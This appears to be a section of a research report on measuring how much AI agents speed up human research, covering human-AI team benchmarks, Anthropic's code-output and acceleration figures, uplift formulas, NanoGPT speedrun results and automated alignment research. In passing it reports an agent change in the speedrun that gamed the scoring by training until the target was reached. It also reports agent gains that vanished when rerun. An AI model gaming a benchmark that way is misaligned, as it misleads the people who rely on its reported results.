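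Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the agent working alone had copied the approach of old code that was in the project as a distraction. The participant recognised this and chose a greedy strategy, which always takes the best immediate step. The agent then suggested refining it with a queue and wrote about 200 lines of code, and the participant checked the result.

They conclude that AI is becoming a partner in reasoning as well as a tool for writing code. The questionnaire is weaker evidence for this than the case study, because someone who solved a problem using the AI's idea is more likely to remember the idea than someone who tried it and failed. The best participants may also have been better at recognising a good suggestion, in which case telling the others to ask for more strategic advice wouldn't help them much.

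### Cost, variation and ageing models

Team tests are expensive. Luo and colleagues paid each participant about $40 for three to four hours' work, $1,800 in total, plus $480 for Copilot accounts. At $50 an hour, METR's minimum rate for timing its tasks, the participants alone would have cost about $7,900. By comparison, the agent run that solved CORE-Bench cost $87.

Comparing AI models, as benchmarks normally do, costs much more. Suppose people solve 31% of tasks with one model and 36% with another. An evaluator would need about 1,400 independent attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even at CentaurEval's rate of $10 an attempt, that would cost about $14,000 per model.

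Kulveit and colleagues think researchers could share platforms and recruit participants in bulk, as medical trials do. They also propose three tiers of testing. Benchmarks of the AI alone would screen every model, tests with simulated people would help developers improve promising ones, and tests with real participants would be only for systems close to release or for setting a baseline in a new field. They concede that simulated people probably show too little of the bias, tiredness and variety of real ones, so tests with them can't replace tests with real participants.

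Another objection is that people vary in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Having each person work both with and without AI, as in CentaurEval, removes much of this noise, but not the differences in how well people work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues say evaluators need to learn to measure these differences early on. Luo and colleagues reduced them by recruiting only regular users of coding agents, all of them East Asian students or recent graduates, and warn that the results may not apply to professional developers.

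Models also improve before a study is finished. Luo and colleagues used the models that Copilot's agent mode offered on 26 July 2025. GPT-5 came out the next month, and much stronger agents were available by the time their paper appeared in 2026. They acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, so some of their problems may no longer need one. Replacing those problems would keep the test difficult but make joint scores hard to compare from year to year, while keeping them would mean that people have nothing to add on a growing share of tasks.

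### ASI-Bench: withdrawing guidance in stages

A person can also help an agent by telling it how to do the work before it starts. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this guidance matters by removing it step by step. It has 60 research tasks in 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics. Each task has four versions of the instructions, with the same goal, data and scoring.

In one task, the agent gets recordings of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to predict what it will look like later. The fullest instructions give the equation behind the pattern and the steps of a numerical method for solving it. The next version describes the type of equation and names some suitable methods. Another version gives only the data and the goal. The last adds distractions to that, including wrong guesses about the equation and chatter about semiconductor markets.

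Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the average score was 50.91 out of 100 with full guidance, 29.10 with only the method, 26.62 with only the data and goal, and 26.99 with distractions added. Removing the detailed procedure accounted for almost 90% of the 24-point drop between full guidance and only the data and goal. Telling agents which method to use raised the average by only about 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents depend heavily on human guidance and that their main weakness is turning a method into a working procedure.

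The 24 points measure how much a complete written procedure raises an agent's score. They don't measure uplift, because nobody worked with the agents, did the tasks by hand for comparison, or timed how long the guidance took to write. The task authors also had a working solution to draw on, but a researcher with a new problem doesn't, and working out the procedure may be most of her job.

As a rough calculation, assume that a task takes a researcher eight hours by hand and that the scores are success rates, although ASI-Bench gives partial credit. Full guidance raises the agent's chance of success from 27% to 51%, which saves her just under two hours of redoing failed tasks on average. If the guidance takes longer than that to write, she would do better to skip it. The limit rises to just under four hours if, whenever she has to redo the task herself, the time she spent on the guidance shortens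 that work by the same amount.

Incomplete guidance can slow an agent down. Agents that were told only which method to use took 32% more time and used 59% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than agents given the full procedure. They also took longer than agents that got no guidance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming the method limited the agents to one approach but left them to work out the missing details.

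The guidance also changed how the best systems compared. With the full procedure, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.29 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 71.78. With only the data and goal, Opus 5 scored 40.70 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.60. A researcher who always writes out the procedure might find the two equally useful, even though their scores for unaided research differ by about 11 points. The figures for Opus 5 come from a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

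### Abilities that solo tests leave out

Several abilities of an agent matter to someone working with it but add little or nothing to its score when it works alone. The evidence is stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

The agents in ASI-Bench could not ask anyone for the missing procedure. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted 200 tasks from five benchmarks, including 40 from ASI-Bench, into conversations with a simulated researcher. In the ASI-Bench tasks, the agent knows only the goal and the simulated researcher has the guidance. In another group of tasks, Wu and colleagues withheld facts that the agent needed and counted how many it recovered by asking. The average share recovered ranged from 63% for GPT-5 nano to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5.

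Agents often asked good questions and still failed the task. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated researcher four different personalities. Depending on the personality, GPT-6 Astra had recovered every missing fact in 20% to 42% of the conversations where it failed. A real researcher might have been able to finish some of those tasks.

Their study provides less evidence about whether agents ask questions at the right time. In one conversation, an agent found that the programming language R was missing from its computer. It stopped and asked whether it could use Python, which would change the statistical method. The simulated researcher agreed, on condition that the agent labelled the results accordingly. That was a good moment to ask, but it is only one example. The study also does not measure how much of a real person's time an agent's questions would take up.

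**Explaining work so that errors are easy to spot.** CentaurEval's participants rated their trust in the AI's explanations at 4.22 out of 5, slightly above their trust in its code, yet 62 of their 90 attempts with AI failed. Trusting an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it helped someone find a mistake. In the large reproducibility trial, teams with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than teams without it. Neither study compares agents by how quickly people find errors in the agents' work, so there is no direct evidence that some agents are better at this than others.

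**Producing partial answers that a person can finish.** Claude Sonnet 4 solved 0.67% of CentaurEval's tasks alone, but its solutions passed 19% of the tests on average. People working with it passed 50%, compared with 34% for people working without it, which suggests that its incomplete work helped them. The share of tests passed is only a rough guide to how much work remains, because one wrong line can make code fail every test, and code that passes most tests may still need a faster algorithm. METR's rough estimates of repair times measure the remaining work more directly.

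The best evidence on how well agents take correction comes from freelance work. *UpBench* (2025), by Yi, Liu and colleagues at the online marketplace Upwork, gave agents 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on the site. Experienced freelancers wrote criteria for each job and graded the results. When an agent failed, it could get their comments on each criterion and try again.

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs on the first attempt and 51.2% after one round of feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 19.9% to 32.3% and GPT-5 from 19.6% to 33.5%. Second attempts succeeded 18% to 23% of the time. Sonnet 4 completed about twice as many jobs as GPT-5 before feedback and about one and a half times as many after it. Yi and colleagues did not have agents retry without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from the second attempt alone.

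Correction also has to be worth the reviewer's time. In a model that Yi and colleagues use, paying for human feedback makes sense when

value of the job > extra cost / increase in success rate

With feedback, GPT-5's success rate rose by about 14 percentage points. If feedback adds $10 to the average cost of a job, it therefore pays off only on jobs worth more than about $70.

None of the team tests described here scores an agent on whether it gives up at a sensible point. Some of CentaurEval's participants let the agent pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 minutes of their hour before checking its work. In another case, the task was to optimise a model "for accuracy", which was not defined. The agent chose a standard training method and kept using it despite poor results, when it should have questioned whether it had understood the goal. Luo and colleagues found these cases by reading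 logs and do not say how common they were. An agent that could tell when it was failing might have avoided both problems, but the agents tested on CORE-Bench v1.1 showed no such ability.

### Agents that score well but are hard to work with

An agent that is more accurate alone can also be less useful to a person working with it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bansal and others, which found that making an AI as accurate as possible can make the human-AI team's work less valuable. They say this is because people find it harder to predict when a more complex model will be wrong.

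Suppose one AI gets 90% of a researcher's tasks right, and all its errors fall within one kind of task that makes up a fifth of her work. She can do that fifth by hand and accept the rest without checking, so she works five times as fast as she would without AI. Another AI gets 95% right, but its errors are scattered, so she has to check every task and redo the 5% that are wrong. If checking takes 30% as long as doing the work, she spends 35% of the original time and works about 2.9 times as fast. The more accurate AI would be better for her only if checking took less than 15% as long as doing the work by hand.

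On Wu and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 48.17 and the older Gemini 3 Flash scored 31.98. But the newer model recovered only 75% of the missing facts, while the older one recovered 90%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The newer model may be better at science and worse at finding out what the researcher knows. However, the same model played both the agent and the researcher in each conversation, so the older model may have recovered more facts because its simulated researcher shared them more readily. Testing both agents with the same researchers, ideally real ones, would distinguish between these explanations.

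## Code output at Anthropic: from lines merged to research speed

AI companies' records show what their staff produce in ordinary work, whereas team tests use tasks that an evaluator has chosen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of the year as they had in 2024. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much AI speeds up researchers. That speedup could be much smaller than eightfold.

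### What Anthropic counted

The 80% is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing misses some lines and the rest includes automatically generated files. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they count scripts and experimental code too. Before Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

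The share of code that Claude writes is poor evidence of how much it speeds up researchers. If a researcher has Claude write exactly the code she would have written, and instructing and checking it takes her as long as writing the code herself, Claude's share is 100% and her speedup is 1x.

The eightfold figure is the increase in lines merged per contributor per day. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per person was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so an eightfold increase would be a larger gain if the baseline included 2025. A contributor is anyone who has written a merged change in the past twelve months, and the figure is an average, so a few very prolific people could raise it a lot. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

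### From code to a researcher's whole output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out how much more research the eightfold figure implies. He estimates serial researcher uplift, where 2x means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, including thinking and writing. His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

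research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code output rises by a factor M, then

researcher uplift = M^β

and 8^0.5 is 2.83.

This is more than the 2x limit that Amdahl's law sets when coding takes up half of research time. But the law assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work, and in that case they would have no use for more than twice as much code, because they could not do enough of the other work to go with it. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that extra code is useful without much more of the other work, or that people are merging code that isn't worth much. Kwa's main estimate assumes the first, and most objections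 to it amount to the second.

Kwa also repeated the calculation with a more general formula. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. At 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions. At 1, the formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, and at higher values code can increasingly take the place of other work. Each row of the table is a different way for code output to have risen eightfold:

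| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code and other work are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, researchers would have merged eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. Coding then takes up little of their day, and they spend the saved hours on other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to produce eight times as much code. Extra code is worth more in this case, but AI has sped up coding less, and the two effects almost cancel out. Kwa thinks Anthropic's researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding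 and are less than 23 times as fast at it as without AI, which rules out an elasticity of substitution below 0.5.

The effects cancel so closely only because the rise happens to be near e², about 7.4. If useful code had risen only 2.5 times, the uplift would be 1.72x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.45x at an elasticity of 2. The uplift also depends heavily on β, which Kwa keeps at one half although he is very unsure of it. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 2x if researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, and 4.3x if they spent 70%.

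### When AI speeds up unimportant code more

AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code on which an expensive experiment depends. Kwa's next model assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27x speedup on low-stakes code would mean a 3x speedup on high-stakes code. It also assumes that neither kind of code easily replaces the other.

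Suppose researchers spent half their coding time on low-stakes code before AI. To merge eight times as many lines, they would have to be about 23 times as fast on low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast on high-stakes code. Most of the extra lines would then be low-stakes, and each would add less value because high-stakes code has grown less. The total value of their code would rise about 6.2 times instead of eight, which gives an uplift of 2.49x. Kwa considers low-stakes shares of coding time between 30% and 90% plausible, and the uplift falls from 2.66x to 2.33x as the share rises across that range.

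### Longer code, barely useful code and misspent time

AI may also use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's first trial completed issues both with and without AI, and Kwa estimates that their changes were 1.83 times as long with it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the model with low-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

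Kwa doubts that the right correction for wordier code is much larger than 2x. Lines merged per person were 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and in his experience the newer models don't write much wordier code, so wordiness can't explain most of the later growth. He is less confident about researchers who work so much faster that they no longer read the code, since nobody would notice it getting longer.

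Some of the extra code also comes from Cadillac tasks. Kwa's colleagues at METR have generated a web page for monitoring long agent runs, and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If AI makes this code 25 times as fast to write, one hour now produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. People choose to spend that hour on these tasks instead of core work, so the code must be worth at least as much as an hour of core work. Each of the 25 hours it would have taken by hand is therefore worth at least 4% of an hour of core work.

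Some work of this kind is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate probably overstates the value of the fixes, as it would for any Cadillac task. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the uplift would fall to 2x only if half of all merged code were worthless.

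All the models assume that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. But researchers may code more than they should because coding with AI is fun or because company policy encourages it. Suppose they should spend half their time coding but now spend 75%. Their other work halves, so even with eight times the code, the uplift is only 2x. Under Kwa's general formula, the same 75% would imply that code is a good substitute for other work and that the uplift is about 2.9x. Records of how researchers spend their time can't distinguish these explanations without evidence of what the extra code achieves.

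Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. It could be too low, because he assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise to 3.22x.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, including Nate Rush, who worked on its first trial. Rush finds a 2x uplift plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be about 1.6x. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. If the largest gains went to people who build products, research would have sped up less than the average suggests. The eightfold figure alone is therefore compatible with an uplift of roughly 1.6x to 3.2x.

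### Merged work at OpenAI

Epoch AI's study of the repository for OpenAI's Codex measures output in estimated hours of work instead of lines, so wordy code distorts it less. Epoch AI had three models estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to write each merged pull request without AI, and told them that length is a weak guide to effort. It took the middle estimate for each of 7,524 pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026, then added up the hours per person per day for 41 core contributors.

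On 8.2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, these contributors produced work that would have taken at least 24 hours without AI. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, although that quarter had only 101 working days in the data, and about 1% in the second half of 2025. It jumped to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026, when lines merged per person at Anthropic also more than doubled. Because the two companies' records were measured in different ways but changed at about the same time, wordy code is less likely to explain the rise at Anthropic.

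Even so, 75% of the working days in the latest quarter produced less than 12 hours' worth of work. The exceptional days also give only an upper bound on the time saved, as Epoch points out, because they may include new tasks. The three models agreed closely on which pull requests took more work, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

Both companies' figures measure merged code, which reflects activity more than results because the code still has to become a finished experiment or a product that people use. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. It has since had Claude review proposed changes before anyone merges them.

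The same problem affects counts of activity across the software industry. GitHub, the website that stores most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026, developers were making 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. A commit can be anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a new product, so the increase doesn't mean developers are producing fourteen times as much useful software.

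### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview that its gains from using AI were "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress. Kwa's estimate of more than 2x was for researcher uplift rather than R&D speedup, so both claims can be true.

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a formula for the difference in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by an AI safety research group:

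R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If both inputs double, research goes twice as fast. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83x gives an R&D speedup of 1.77x, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5x. Kwa and Anthropic could therefore both be right. The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, and he also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for researcher uplift. With 0.3, an uplift of 2.83x would give a speedup of only 1.37x, and doubling the speed would require an uplift of 10x. With 0.7, an uplift of 2.83x would give a speedup of 2.07x.

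Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. On that assumption, an uplift of 2.83x would speed up AI progress as a whole by about 1.5x, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3x. Anthropic's statement was about overall progress, so these figures are the better comparison.

Anthropic's own estimate was much higher. It wrote that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed, which implies 40x, since its staff had reported about 4x. Greenblatt is very sceptical, and under his formula 40x would speed up overall progress more than fivefold. He wants Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let an outside reviewer check it.

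Applying Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas to Anthropic's code output in each quarter shows how much the gain shrinks at each step:

| Quarter | Lines merged per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5x | 1.58x | 1.29x |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8x | 2.41x | 1.62x |
| Q2 2026 | 8x | 2.83x | 1.77x |

Over roughly the same period, METR's 50% horizon for Anthropic's best model rose from about five hours to at least 16 hours. The horizon and code output both more than tripled, while the estimated R&D speedup rose by less than 40%. If the formulas are roughly right, an agent's score when working alone can grow much faster than the pace of research, even when people make full use of the better agent.

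R&D speedup also excludes growth in computing power, which Kwa says is tripling every year. If Anthropic had eight times as much computing power in two years and a researcher uplift of 3.5x, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just reach the doubling that Anthropic watches for.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower and notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

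Greenblatt considers a 4x uplift very unlikely and complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. His own low-confidence guess for that time is about 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. He believes that well-informed staff who have thought about the question would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey at the company provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

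In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. By Greenblatt's formula, a true uplift of 12x would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast.

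### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's official position on how much AI speeds up its research moved closer to a doubling over the summer. In July, the company wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that the model was far from able to substitute for the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7x in its later card for Haiku 5.5.

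The public wording of the August report may have been too cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026), reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR read both versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

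METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models.

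METR measures research output by the scores AI agents get when working alone, so any weakness in the benchmarks carries over to its estimate. It warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models.

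METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle these questions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by exactly how much. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite, saying that in her reading Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

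Greenblatt's formula can be solved for researcher uplift using METR's estimate. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up overall progress by 1.8x, which requires a researcher uplift of about 4.2x. If the pace has risen only 1.4 times and AI's share is the same, the uplift is about 2x. Both figures are relative to progress between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat, so the uplift compared with no AI would be somewhat higher. The benchmark evidence is therefore consistent with both Kwa's 2.5x and the 4x that staff reported in March. The two estimates describe the first half of 2026, and Anthropic has had stronger models since.

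## Agents working alone: the NanoGPT speedrun and open research questions

METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on benchmarks, in which every task has a score. An agent can work on such a task for days without help because it can measure whether each change was an improvement. Agents working alone now match or beat people on some problems that have a score, but a lot of research has none. In a 2026 test on open research questions, agents did all the programming but wrote papers that experts rejected.

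### Pricing a 1% improvement

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants all use eight Nvidia chips of the same type and stop when the model's error on a fixed set of text falls to a target level. They can change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

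METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of improvements made by people and by agents. Two of the most active contributors estimated that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then scaled the results up to match the contributors' figures. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement made by people costs about $2,500, and the whole contest has taken about $250,000 of labour.

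METR then had six models work alone on a record from March 2026, with up to five days and $10,000 each for the model and its chips. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent is a better buy than people only below that budget. For example, suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement with its first $500 and another 0.2% after that, however much it spends. People would need $3,000 for 1.2%, so the horizon is $3,000. The agent saves the most at $500, where it has done work that would cost $2,500 if people did it, and saves nothing at its horizon.

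GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress; their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, with a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300. By METR's figures, a 1.5% gain corresponds to about 24 hours of human work, compared with the 1,650 hours people have put into the contest.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas mergeable, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change kept training until the error reached the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, but described most of the changes as fiddling with settings.

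The horizons depend heavily on what METR assumes people would charge:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human cost may well be above $2,500, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average he and the other contributor reported for the work itself. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs.

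METR measured agents and people working separately. It expects people who use agents well to beat both, but has not measured this. The contest's history doesn't settle the question either. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by originality and found that four credited an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four contained a deep idea, though they resembled recent human records. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the people steered the agents or how many attempts failed.

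### Large gains on code that nobody has optimised

Agents do far better when the starting point leaves more room for improvement. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

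These figures are self-reported and measure how much faster the code runs, not how much faster a researcher works. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved and should not be read as a speedup of real training. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the AI training infrastructure company Prime Intellect, reports results for newer models on another version of the speedrun, which aims to use as few training steps as possible. Agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, with no internet access, and the best human result was 2,600. Over 153 runs with 18 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps in almost nine days and closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human result. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap by cutting the number of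 steps by 8%. The same model had gained only about 1.5% when METR started it from a record that people had spent two years improving, although the two versions of the contest measure different things.

Prime Intellect reports that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them better. They repeated borderline experiments and returned to ideas that had failed earlier, while weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run.

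### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents can make large gains and then stall. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. A person can reach every apple. An agent picks faster for the same money but can only reach the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

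Here λ is the share of apples that the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples per unit of spending. The first term is the apples left on the lower branches, which both people and agents can reach, and the second is the apples left higher up, which only people can reach.

Suppose agents can reach half of the possible improvements to an algorithm, and measure spending in weeks of a researcher's pay. The researcher finds improvements at a rate of 2% of the remaining total per week. Agents find those within their reach at a rate of 50% per week for the same money. She should spend on agents first and return to doing the work herself when an extra dollar is worth the same either way. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on agents reaches

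ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)) / r_A

which is ln(24) / 0.5, or about 6.4 weeks.

By then, the agents have found 48% of all the possible improvements, which would have taken the researcher 33 weeks. Research is about five times as fast over those 6.4 weeks. But after that, she again finds 2% of the remaining improvements each week. The agents have saved her about 26 weeks, so the average speedup is 1.5x over a year and 1.25x over two.

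Running the agents again doesn't repeat the gain. With another 6.4 weeks of spending, the agents would find only 2% more of the original total, while the researcher would find about 6% with the same money. This is also why an agent's horizon is shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on. METR started its agents from a record that already included some AI contributions, which probably lowered the agents' results.

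A better agent reaches higher branches and produces another burst of gains. If new models come out every few months, the bursts can merge into a higher pace that lasts as long as the models keep improving. The apple-picking model leaves out two ways the pace could rise. People's discoveries may create new easy improvements for agents to find, and AI may make people faster at their own work. The model therefore describes work delegated to agents, and a low ceiling on what agents find alone is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up the people it assists.

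An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, gives some evidence for the pattern. He left an agent to improve his code for training a small language model. Over about two days it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training 11% faster. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking. It is less clear how much human work such a burst replaces. Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and METR's later result for Opus 4.8 comes to about three working days.

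### Automated alignment researchers

Agents can also do well on a scorable problem that looks more like research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells.

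Anthropic published a broader study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

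For each behaviour, agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps would score 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%, so agents could not do well by ignoring a difficult benchmark. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

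For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

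The conditions were also unequal, because the agents could try repeatedly, while the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. Anthropic therefore regards the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results, which inflates it.

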